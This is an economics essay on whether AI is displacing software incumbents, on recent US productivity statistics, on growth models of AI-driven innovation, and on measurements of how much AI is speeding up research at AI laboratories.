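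Software companies' revenue did not collapse. Of the 13 software companies in the S&P 500 that had reported their latest results by late August, only one had missed its revenue forecast, according to 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026). Analysts raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 per cent at the end of March to 20.6 per cent in October. By then the index was at its highest level since November 2025. Henriques (2026) calls the sell-off a misguided panic in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*.

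But the recovery in share prices is no better as evidence than the fall. 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026) cites a broker's analysis of 49 software companies between the end of June and early October. The median share price rose by 45 per cent, mostly because investors had changed their minds about the future. The price they would pay for each dollar of expected earnings rose by 32 per cent, while earnings per share rose by only 8 per cent.

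They changed their minds again within weeks. The table combines figures from Wheatley and Moadel (2026), *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*. ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to manage work.

| | ServiceNow, October | Salesforce, December |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the latest quarter | $4.11 billion | $11.63 billion |
| What analysts had expected | $4.09 billion | $11.47 billion |
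| Company's forecast for the next quarter | $4.25–4.26 billion | $12.14–12.29 billion |
| What analysts had expected | $4.36 billion | $12.34 billion |
| Forecast growth in contracted revenue | 18.5% | 9% |
| Immediate fall in share price | 19% | over 10% |

Both companies sold more than analysts had expected, but their shares fell because of their forecasts. The revenue that customers had already contracted to pay was still growing at both. ServiceNow attributed part of its slowdown to some customers renewing early, so those customers were staying.

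Revenue is a late sign of displacement. Suppose all of a company's customers have three-year contracts and a third of these end each year. If 30 per cent of the customers who can leave do so, revenue falls by only 10 per cent in the first year. Salesforce says it has extended the length of its contracts across all types of customer. Longer contracts could mean customers are loyal, but they also mean any losses will take longer to appear in revenue.

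Revenue can also grow while customers leave. A company that loses a tenth of its customers and charges the rest 25 per cent more grows its revenue by 12.5 per cent, close to the 13 per cent growth that Salesforce reported for the year to its latest quarter. Salesforce also completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the customer-service company Fin during that quarter, and acquired revenue counts towards growth. The share of customers who renew, and the suppliers chosen by those who don't, would be a better test of displacement than total revenue.

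The figures up to December 2026 are evidence of slower growth at some large software companies, but not of widespread displacement. Displacement may require more computing power than was available in 2026. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software firms.

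## Whether reallocation and productivity growth have risen

By the end of 2026, few established firms had clearly lost their markets to AI start-ups, but AI could still be moving sales and workers from less productive firms to more productive ones. This shift would raise the economy's average productivity even if no single firm improved.

### How economists split productivity growth

Suppose an industry has two firms. One has a productivity of 1.0 and 60 per cent of the market, and the other has a productivity of 1.5 and 40 per cent. The industry's average productivity, weighted by market share, is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the firms swap shares, the average rises to 1.3, a gain of 8.3 per cent, although neither firm has become more productive. Economists call this gain the between-firm part of productivity growth. If both firms instead became 5 per cent more productive and kept their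 shares, the average would rise to 1.26, and the whole gain would be within firms.

New firms and closures change the average too. One common method compares each newcomer with the industry's old average:

contribution of entry = newcomer's market share × (newcomer's productivity − old average)

A closure counts in the opposite way, so the average rises when a firm with below-average productivity shuts down.

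Suppose a newcomer with a productivity of 1.3 takes 10 points of market share from the weaker firm. The average rises from 1.2 to 1.23. Of that 0.03 gain, only 0.01 counts as entry. The other 0.02 counts as movement between firms because the weaker firm shrank, even though the newcomer caused it to shrink. The entry figure alone can therefore understate what newcomers contribute. Entry can also lower average productivity. If the same newcomer took its 10 points from the stronger firm instead, the average would fall to 1.18.

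Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, object that this method mismeasures innovation because it uses revenue per worker to judge improvement within a firm. At Walmart, revenue per worker grew little while employment grew rapidly, because the company innovated mostly by opening more shops. Klenow and Li therefore measure innovation by growth in market share, reasoning that a firm with better products wins more customers and hires more people to serve them.

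### How much past growth came from creative destruction

Nobody can observe which product replaced which across a whole economy, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred it from how firms gain and lose jobs. If creative destruction were the only source of growth, firms would grow and shrink in jumps. A one-product firm that captured a second product would double in size, and a two-product firm that lost one would halve. A firm that improves its own product grows more gradually.

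A study of all private American firms outside farming from 1983 to 2013 found that large jumps were too rare for creative destruction to be the main source of growth. It attributes about 25 per cent of growth to creative destruction and most of the rest to incumbents improving their own products. The share due to creative destruction fell between the first and last decades of the data.

Klenow and Li used the same records but treated each shop, office or factory as a product. New workplaces were smaller on average than existing ones, which suggests most offered something new instead of taking over an existing market. Many workplaces that closed were tiny, so they had probably become obsolete gradually. With this method, Klenow and Li attributed only 13 per cent of growth to creative destruction, 27 per cent to new varieties and about 60 per cent to firms' improvements to their own products.

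These shares seem low compared with famous cases such as Amazon displacing bookshops, partly because a slightly better product can take over a whole market, but only the improvement counts as growth.

The method may also miss creative destruction in software. A software company can take a rival's customers without either company opening or closing an office. It adds staff at its existing office while the rival cuts staff, and Klenow and Li would count the hiring as a company improving its own products. The 13 per cent is therefore more believable for shops and restaurants than for the industries where AI start-ups are most common.

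### What fewer new firms cost

When fewer new firms enter, growth falls by more than the figure for creative destruction suggests, because new firms also bring new varieties. Klenow and Li estimate that each year's new firms contribute about a third of that year's growth. They estimate that firms up to five years old contribute about half, though they employ less than a fifth of all workers, while firms with at least 5,000 employees contribute only 11 per cent and employ a quarter. Garcia-Macia and colleagues give entrants a smaller role because they assume that entrants' improvements are the same average size as other firms', and entrants employ few people.

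The American firm entry rate fell by 38 per cent between 1980 and 2018. If new firms produced a third of growth before the fall, and each new firm contributed as much afterwards, growth would be about 13 per cent lower, falling from, say, 1.5 to 1.3 per cent a year. That loss is much smaller than the slowdown after 2005, when growth fell from 2.82 to 1.03 per cent a year by Klenow and Li's measure.

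Klenow and Li's data are also evidence against a close link between entry and growth. Entry and the movement of jobs between firms fell throughout the period they cover, yet growth more than doubled between 1996 and 2005. Firms' improvements to their own products accounted for 89 per cent of that acceleration and 80 per cent of the slowdown that followed.

Alon, Berger and colleagues, in *Older and Slower*, are more worried about the decline in start-ups. They find that productivity grows fastest at the youngest firms and that this advantage fades quickly with age, so a steady supply of new firms matters.

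These estimates all leave out the effect of entrants on the firms they threaten. An incumbent that improves its product because it fears a challenger adds to "own innovation", even if the challenger never appears. If AI suppliers or dominant platforms removed the threat, some of that 60 per cent could disappear too. So the claim that less entry means much less growth depends mainly on this indirect effect, which is harder to measure. Kakhbod and colleagues found that industries with more creative destruction had no faster productivity growth, and this also holds in official figures that include unlisted firms.

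Growth can also suffer if good firms stop expanding. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, studied why jobs move between American firms less than they used to. They found that firms had come to respond less to shocks to their productivity, so a firm that became more productive added fewer workers than a similar firm would have in earlier decades. The shocks themselves had become more varied, so the decline did not happen because firms had become more alike.

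In the two-firm example, if the better firm gains only 10 points of market share instead of 20, average productivity rises to 1.25 instead of 1.3. AI could reverse this change if it lets good firms serve more customers without finding and training more staff. Economists would then have to measure reallocation by sales instead of jobs, because a firm could double its market share without hiring anyone.

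### The latest American figures

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is growing faster in the United States than it did in the 2010s. It grew by about 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The newer rate is close to the 2.3 per cent average Peters gives for 1947 to 2005.

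Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 per cent over the year to that quarter. Growth must therefore have averaged about 1.6 per cent in the three quarters before.

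Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment, even if nobody has innovated. Total factor productivity removes that effect. The table gives preliminary estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), for private businesses outside farming:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in labour productivity | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Part due to more capital per hour worked | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
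| Part due to a more skilled workforce | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Part due to total factor productivity | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

Total factor productivity grew by 1.0 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. But its growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while AI was spreading through businesses.

Later revisions can change measured productivity growth. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters in a row and left output unchanged, which alone raised measured productivity growth. The pickup is also within the normal range for the United States. Output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

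### Is AI responsible?

The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of the evidence, used to think that AI's gains in particular jobs were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were beginning to appear.

If AI caused the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. The evidence is mixed. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with more AI had faster productivity growth, but AI explained little of the national change. A few industries accounted for most of the gains. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) also found a positive but inconclusive relationship. CSIS tried six measures of AI exposure, one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted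 which industries sped up between 2022 and 2024.

These comparisons are imprecise. The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels 2026) estimates its effect indirectly. The paper's baseline model suggests that AI raises productivity. The other studies could easily miss a modest effect, especially those with data that end in 2024, but they should have detected one large enough to drive the national figures.

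The timing of the productivity pickup is a better argument against AI as the main cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve Board economists (2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably reflects changes from before generative AI spread. Earlier investment in automation may be one of those changes. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* notes that companies facing rising costs have invested heavily in many kinds of automation for several years. It treats AI as a plausible contributor, though probably not the only one.

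### Start-ups, surplus workers and data centres

New firms could have caused the pickup instead. Pethokoukis (2026) points out that many recent business applications come from industries that have usually added jobs quickly. Their timing fits better than AI's, because some firms founded in the 2020 surge have had several years to grow.

The increase in jobs at new firms is too small to explain much of the rise in productivity growth by itself. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.1 percentage points, from 1.3 to 2.4 per cent. Relative to population, employers in their first year had only about 4 per cent more jobs in 2025 than in 2019. If new firms produce a third of growth, a 4 per cent rise in their contribution would lift a growth rate of 1.5 per cent by about 0.02 points. Even a 20 per cent rise would add only 0.1 points. Start-ups could explain much more only if recent ones are far more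 productive than earlier ones or have pushed incumbents to improve.

CSIS prefers an explanation based on the business cycle. Suppose a company needs 100 workers but keeps 110 through a slump because it expects demand to return. If it later lets ten go and produces as much as before, output per worker rises by 10 per cent with no new technology. CSIS finds that growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021.

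The pattern also looks different from the internet boom. Between 1995 and 2000, American output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its usual rate. Since 2022, output has grown at roughly its old pace while businesses have added far fewer hours of work. Total factor productivity grew by just 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after the San Francisco Fed adjusted it for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment.

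That last figure is the strongest evidence against a technology boom, though a single year of this measure can easily mislead. The industry evidence is weaker than CSIS suggests. An industry with unusually many workers in 2021 was likely to hire less afterwards whatever the reason, and the test concerns hours, not productivity. A company can also shed its surplus workers only once, so a surplus from 2021 becomes a weaker explanation the longer productivity keeps growing at more than 2 per cent.

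Some of the measured productivity growth may be a counting error. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* discusses the possibility that official data miss hours worked by unauthorised immigrants. If hours actually grew by 1 per cent but the statistics recorded only 0.5 per cent, measured productivity growth would be half a percentage point too high.

Data centres have raised American GDP by less than their cost suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without them. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American output, so the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Rising share prices also encouraged people to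 spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent.

Most of that is extra demand, which took extra workers to meet. Furman estimates that the two booms together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting the increase in workers of roughly 0.3 per cent leaves a gain in output per worker of about 0.3 per cent over a little more than two years, or less than 0.15 points a year. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman sees some signs of these but calls them "debatable and not large".

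### A comparison with Europe

Comparing Europe with the United States provides a rough check on these explanations, because European firms can use the same AI models. Productivity in the euro area and Britain grew slowly in the years after the pandemic, while American productivity picked up. If AI caused the difference, we would expect American firms to have adopted much more of it than European firms did.

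American companies have adopted AI somewhat more than companies in continental Europe. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) counts a listed company as an adopter once it has described using AI on its earnings calls in two consecutive quarters. By the end of 2025, about 43 per cent of American companies qualified, compared with 32 per cent in continental Europe and 53 per cent in Britain. Despite its higher adoption rate, Britain had no pickup in productivity growth like America's.

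The gap in AI adoption between the United States and continental Europe is also too small to explain the difference in their productivity growth. By the same study's estimate, revenue per employee has grown about 1.6 percentage points a year faster at adopters than at similar companies since ChatGPT's release. If that held across the economy, an 11-point gap in adoption would explain less than 0.2 points of difference in annual growth. But companies that talk about AI don't necessarily use it well, and American managers may get more from it, as they did from earlier information technology.

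The same calculation gives a larger number for the United States alone. If 43 per cent of the economy gained 1.6 points a year, national productivity growth would rise by about 0.7 points, more than half of the pickup. That figure is close to an upper limit, because listed companies use AI more than small firms do and some of the adopters' extra revenue probably came from competitors. Revenue that moves from one company to another does not raise national output unless the company that gains it produces more with the same resources. The estimate is also only weakly significant.

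### Why AI's effect may appear late

AI has had a small effect so far, but it could still have a big one later. New technology often requires firms to retrain people, clean up their data and reorganise their work. These efforts are investments, but statisticians record much of the spending on them only as a cost, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve.

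Statistics can understate a company's productivity while it builds an AI system and exaggerate its productivity growth afterwards. Suppose a company's 100 workers normally produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to build an AI system for processing orders, and the other 90 produce 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the statistics don't count the system, although it is valuable. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and produce 105 units with the new system. Measured productivity rises by nearly 17 per cent, although the company produces only 5 per cent more than it did before the investment.

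Rice and Guerrini found this pattern when they compared 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted AI. Adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly before ChatGPT's release, and faster afterwards. About half of that improvement came from slower hiring, so it is not clear evidence that AI helps companies sell more.

Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson thinks the "harvest phase" of the J-curve has begun nationally. Ma wrote in February 2026 that productivity growth had doubled in 2025, but official estimates published a month later put growth well above the average of the 2010s and below the 2024 rate. Almost any national figure can be made to fit the J-curve, because weak growth can mean that firms are still investing and strong growth can mean that they have started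 to benefit. To test it, economists need to know how much firms are spending on reorganisation, which the statistics leave out.

AI use is also widespread but limited within firms. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. Rice and Guerrini contrast results like this with experiments on single tasks, such as one in which customer-support workers became 15 per cent more productive. These findings are compatible. If support takes up 5 per cent of a company's hours, a 15 per cent gain there raises the company's productivity by about 0.75 per cent, which an executive could easily miss.

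### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the American pickup differ more in what they imply for the next few years than in how well they fit the last few:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI in existing firms | Industries that use AI heavily pull ahead, and total factor productivity grows even after adjusting for how hard firms work their staff and equipment |
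| Start-ups | Firms founded since 2020 gain market share, mostly from less productive ones |
| Release of surplus workers | Growth falls back towards 1.3 per cent a year once firms hire normally again |
| Data centres and share prices | If both booms end, GDP growth slows by about half a point in the first year |
| Uncounted hours | Later revisions add hours and lower productivity growth |

Judging by current data, start-ups and data centres are probably not the main cause of faster productivity growth, because their likely effects are too small. It is not yet possible to tell from the data whether the cause is a modest contribution from AI, firms shedding surplus workers, or both.

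Aggregate productivity figures are even less useful for judging whether AI is ending or speeding the replacement of old firms by new ones. Growth of 2.4 per cent a year could come from established firms improving what they already sell, or from entrants and other challengers taking customers from weaker firms. Only linked records of individual firms' sales, jobs and age can distinguish the two. The records that Garcia-Macia and colleagues and Klenow and Li used ended in 2013, and their studies came out in 2019 and 2020. With a similar lag, a comparable breakdown of growth in 2026 would appear in about 2032.

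## What happens if AI does the innovating

Schumpeter expected creative destruction to end even if growth continued. In his 1942 book he forecast that innovation would become routine work for "teams of trained specialists who turn out what is required". Companies would calculate what had once taken a flash of insight, and a public used to constant novelty would stop resisting it. Entrepreneurs, who had pushed new things through against habit and opposition, would have nothing left to do. He compared this with warfare, where he thought office work was replacing the commander's personal force. Giant bureaucratic companies would then push out small and medium-sized firms, and capitalism would drift towards socialism.

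### Why the forecast failed

The forecast was half right. Large companies did make much of their research routine, and Klenow and Li attribute about 60 per cent of American growth between 1983 and 2013 to firms improving their own products. But new firms kept building new industries. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed a computer with windows and a mouse in the 1970s, but Apple and Microsoft made fortunes from the idea. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, and digital cameras later ruined Kodak.

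Both companies had specialists who could invent the product, but they were unwilling to bet on something that didn't fit their existing business, as Arrow's replacement effect would predict. Venture capital then gave outsiders, and employees who disagreed with their managers, the money to make that bet themselves. No one could calculate in advance which products would sell. Schumpeter had made this point in 1911, when he described economic development as "spontaneous and discontinuous change", in a passage that Dalton and Logan quote.

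AI revives the part of Schumpeter's forecast about specialists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when they have to choose the goal. Schumpeter made almost the same distinction between specialists, who produce what is required, and entrepreneurs, who decide what to attempt.

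The gap in judgement is narrowing. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next experiment is a much smaller decision than choosing which company to found. Good advice may not be enough either. Kodak's managers already had an engineer who had built a digital camera, so an AI system's advice to bet on the technology might not have changed their decision.

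### A machine step and a human step

In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones model a case in which machines do one part of innovation and people still do the other. A new general-purpose technology, as electricity once was, has to appear before researchers can invent a product that uses it. Each general-purpose technology is a by-product of experience with the previous one, not the result of research aimed at it. New ones arrive at an average rate of μ (mu) a year, and AI raises μ.

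The economy alternates between two phases. While a new technology waits for a product, an amount of labour z goes into research, which succeeds at the rate λz. Once the product exists, everyone works in production until the next technology arrives. Average growth is the size of one innovation divided by the average length of a full cycle:

g = ln γ / (1/λz + 1/μ)

Suppose each innovation raises productivity by 10 per cent, so γ is 1.1, and each step takes five years on average. A cycle then lasts ten years, and growth is just under 1 per cent a year. If AI makes the machine step instant and the same number of people stay in research, a cycle lasts five years and growth doubles to 1.9 per cent.

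Whether people stay in research depends on how much a finished product is worth. Let V₂ be the value of owning the newest product before the next technology arrives. Let V₁ be its value afterwards, while researchers are working on a replacement. The corresponding yearly profits are π₂ and π₁, r is the interest rate, and w is the wage researchers could earn in production, all except r measured relative to current productivity. The model then has three conditions:

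w = λγV₂

rV₂ = π₂ − μ(V₂ − V₁)

rV₁ = π₁ − λzV₁

Under the first, research pays as much as production. Under the others, an owner loses part of the product's value when a new technology arrives and the rest when researchers finish developing the replacement.

Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that as μ grows without limit, research falls to zero and growth tapers off. They reason that each innovation would lose its market so soon that nobody would pay people to complete one.

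The equations in their December 2017 draft do not give this result. When μ is very large, the next technology arrives at once, so V₂ equals V₁. The last condition then makes V₁ equal to π₁ / (r + λz), the value of an innovation in the basic Aghion-Howitt model. Research therefore settles at the same level as in that model. With the numbers used for the basic model earlier, where λ is 2.7, growth ends up at 1.9 per cent, not zero.

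In these equations, the existing product loses customers only to a finished replacement, not to a new technology alone, and finishing a replacement requires people. If everybody gave up research, the existing product would keep its market forever, so an innovation would be very valuable and some people would return to research.

Research collapses only under a stronger assumption, which is that the owner's profit ends as soon as the machine step is complete. V₁ is then zero, and

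V₂ = π₂ / (r + μ)

This is the basic model's formula with μ as the replacement rate. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an innovation that earns 1 a year is worth only 0.08 if machine steps come every month. Research stops at a much lower frequency. With λ at 2.7, it is unprofitable for everyone once machine steps come more often than about every four and a half years. If AI also doubled λ, research would stop once they came more often than about every two years.

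This assumption fits some products much better than others. Suppose a start-up sells a tool that helps an AI model work through long contracts. If the next AI model can read them unaided, customers cancel as soon as it comes out, before anyone has built a better tool. But when an AI system proposes a better drug, the old drug loses no sales until somebody has tested the new one, won approval and manufactured it. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore a reasonable worry for small software firms that fill gaps in today's AI, but a poor forecast for the economy as a whole.

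### What would keep research going

Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that if machines could do the human step as well, growth would not taper off and could become explosive. Each innovation would still earn money only briefly, but it would cost little to invent. A product that earns $1 million a year and lasts a month brings in about $83,000. That would not pay five researchers for a year, but it would easily cover $20,000 of computing. Whether innovation stays profitable would then depend on how fast the cost of inventing a product falls compared with the time it stays on the market.

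Aghion, Jones and Jones also note that the collapse may not happen if speeding up the machine step costs money. Companies would stop paying for it once human research stopped, because a new technology with no products earns nothing. That would keep μ low enough for some research to continue. But if AI makes the machine step almost free, cost no longer prevents the collapse.

Governments could protect innovators' profits, but ordinary patents would do little because they block copies, not better products. If the law instead guaranteed each innovator three years before anyone could sell a replacement, an innovation would be worth about 2.8 years of profit. In the example, that is too little to keep people in research with λ at 2.7, but enough if AI has also doubled λ. Even then, with improvements of 10 per cent, growth in that market could never exceed about 3.2 per cent a year. Making each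 innovator pay royalties to the previous one would avoid the delay, but it would reduce the newcomer's own reward.

A large firm can protect itself by making every innovation in the series itself. When its new product replaces its old one, it loses no business to a rival, so it doesn't matter much how briefly each product lasts. But it gains less from each new product than an outsider would, because of the replacement effect. If the gain still covered the cost of developing the product, the result would be close to Schumpeter's forecast, with products becoming obsolete while the company making them stays in place.

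Public funding would end research's dependence on profit, because scientists on a government salary can work on an idea whether or not it will earn anything. If the state paid 7.4 per cent of the workforce to do research, the share in the basic example, and the machine step were instant, growth would stay at 1.9 per cent however short-lived the profits, but the public payroll would be enormous. Private firms would also still have to turn published results into products, and they will do so only if the profit lasts long enough to cover the cost.

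### Slow tasks and scarce ideas

Even if somebody always paid for research, some essential tasks might be hard to speed up. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI makes the design instant, the drug still takes eight years, so development is only 1.25 times as fast.

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to the whole economy, using an old argument by the economist William Baumol. In their formula, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A simple version has two equally important tasks, with productivities a and b:

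Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If a and b are both 1, output Y is 1. If a becomes infinite and b stays at 1, output rises only to 2. Computing is a real example. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further improvement.

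Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies a similar argument to AI laboratories, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If coding takes half of a team's time and the rest of the work cannot go faster, then faster coding can at most double the team's output.

Good ideas may also become harder to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe the growth of A, the stock of ideas, as

dA/dt = R × Aᵠ

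R is research effort, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When people do the research, R cannot grow much faster than the number of researchers, unless machines take over some tasks and the same people concentrate on the rest. When machines do all the research, a richer economy can buy more of them, so R grows with A. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to Aᵠ.

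Suppose the stock of ideas, A, is growing by 2 per cent a year when machines take over research. If φ is 0.5, growth reaches 2.8 per cent by the time A has doubled, keeps accelerating, and in the model becomes infinite after 100 years. If φ is −0.5, growth has slowed to 1.4 per cent by the time A has doubled. Fully automating research can therefore lead to an explosion or a slowdown, depending on φ, which economists cannot measure well. Aghion, Jones and Jones think the evidence points to a low value on average, because innovation seems to be getting harder.

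AI could remove one reason discoveries are getting harder to make, which is that people need longer and longer to learn what others have already discovered. A machine can absorb far more of that knowledge. But if the easy discoveries are gone, AI may search better without changing what is left to find.

Slow tasks and scarce ideas hold back growth, but they also protect innovators. If every new drug needs eight years of tests, so does the one that will replace it, and the first drug's owner has years to recover the cost. Research collapses in the two-step model only if replacement is very fast, so a collapse is less likely the more the economy depends on slow tasks. The firms that profit most may then be the ones that control the slow tasks, for example by running clinical trials or owning factories, and many of these are incumbents.

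### Owners and renters of computing power

A company can already buy some research by the hour. In one Anthropic experiment described by The Next Web, AI agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap for about $18,000, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. If most research worked like this, it is unclear whether innovations would come from the owners of computing power or from anyone who could rent it.

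Owners of AI models have the advantage when everyone knows the goal and whoever makes the most attempts wins. They can also use their best models before renting them out, or keep them for themselves. They may also learn what their customers are working on from the customers' requests, unless contracts forbid them to look.

Laboratories that own their computers have less of a cost advantage over start-ups than it might seem. Suppose an hour of computing costs a laboratory $2 to provide and rents for $6. If customers would have rented every hour, each hour the laboratory uses for its own research costs it $6 in lost rental income, the same price a start-up pays. The laboratory's cost is only $2 an hour when the machines would otherwise stand idle.

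The argument for renters is that somebody has to know what is worth looking for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People usually decided what to do, and Claude decided how to do it. The more expertise people had in their own field, the more work Claude did per instruction. On coding tasks, people from every major occupation did what they had set out to do.

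A hospital nurse who knows why the staff rota keeps failing can therefore use AI to build software that fixes it, while the owner of a data centre is unlikely to have noticed the problem. The software may not find buyers, so it is not yet a successful innovation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that anybody can use its product. But the example fits Schumpeter's original 1911 theory well, in which banks financed entrepreneurs. A company that rents out computing power plays a similar part to those banks, and can make a good profit without making the innovation itself.

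Renters should therefore do best where useful knowledge is scattered across thousands of trades, and owners where a computer can score the result, as in designing algorithms, because owners can run more attempts. If AI learns to choose goals well, renters will lose much of their advantage and keep only what an owner of computing power could not easily get, such as their customers' trust, private data or a licence to practise.

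### How much AI speeds up research now

AI laboratories are the best place to look for early effects, because they have the strongest models and can test many of their ideas on a computer. In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

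Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so the company relied on its own product to assess that product's work. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and AI cut that time to zero, the remaining work would still take 74 per cent of the original time, and research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

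METR's outside assessment measured speed more directly, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI raised the pace of progress by about 80 per cent if the true factor is 2, and by about 32 per cent if it is 1.4.

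Anthropic gave a similar estimate in a public document in August, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind Schumpeter would have given to specialists. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning.

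This acceleration would be surprising if ideas were quickly running out in AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) That counts against a strongly negative φ in this field for now. However, a year of rapid progress with growing resources is too little to measure φ, and what holds for software may not hold for medicine or energy.

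At the end of November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and had contributed to a faster release schedule (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is an executive's judgement, not a measurement, and a laboratory can release models more often without improving them any faster.

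The AI industry is also a test of whether rapid replacement discourages innovators. A leading model now often loses its lead within months, yet laboratories keep building new ones. This is some evidence that rapid replacement does not make research collapse, but AI may be a special case. The large laboratories often replace their own models, and investors may accept short-lived profits now because they hope for a monopoly later.

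Outside AI laboratories, testing seems to be the slow step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments remain slow and expensive, and that scientists are unlikely to test an AI's hypothesis without some reason to expect a result. AI can propose many drug molecules, for example, but companies still have to test them in clinical trials.

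Even if untested ideas pile up, science has not necessarily slowed down. Suppose a laboratory used to have four ideas a month and test three of them, and with AI it has ten ideas and tests five. The laboratory now tests more ideas than before, even though its backlog grows by five a month instead of one.

This evidence supports the two-step model's division between a fast machine step and a slower step that still needs people. It does not support the assumption behind the predicted collapse in research, because an untested hypothesis takes no customers from existing products. Where testing is slow, AI is more likely to leave companies with too many ideas to choose from than to wipe out their profits suddenly, so there is still work for entrepreneurs who can pick the right one.
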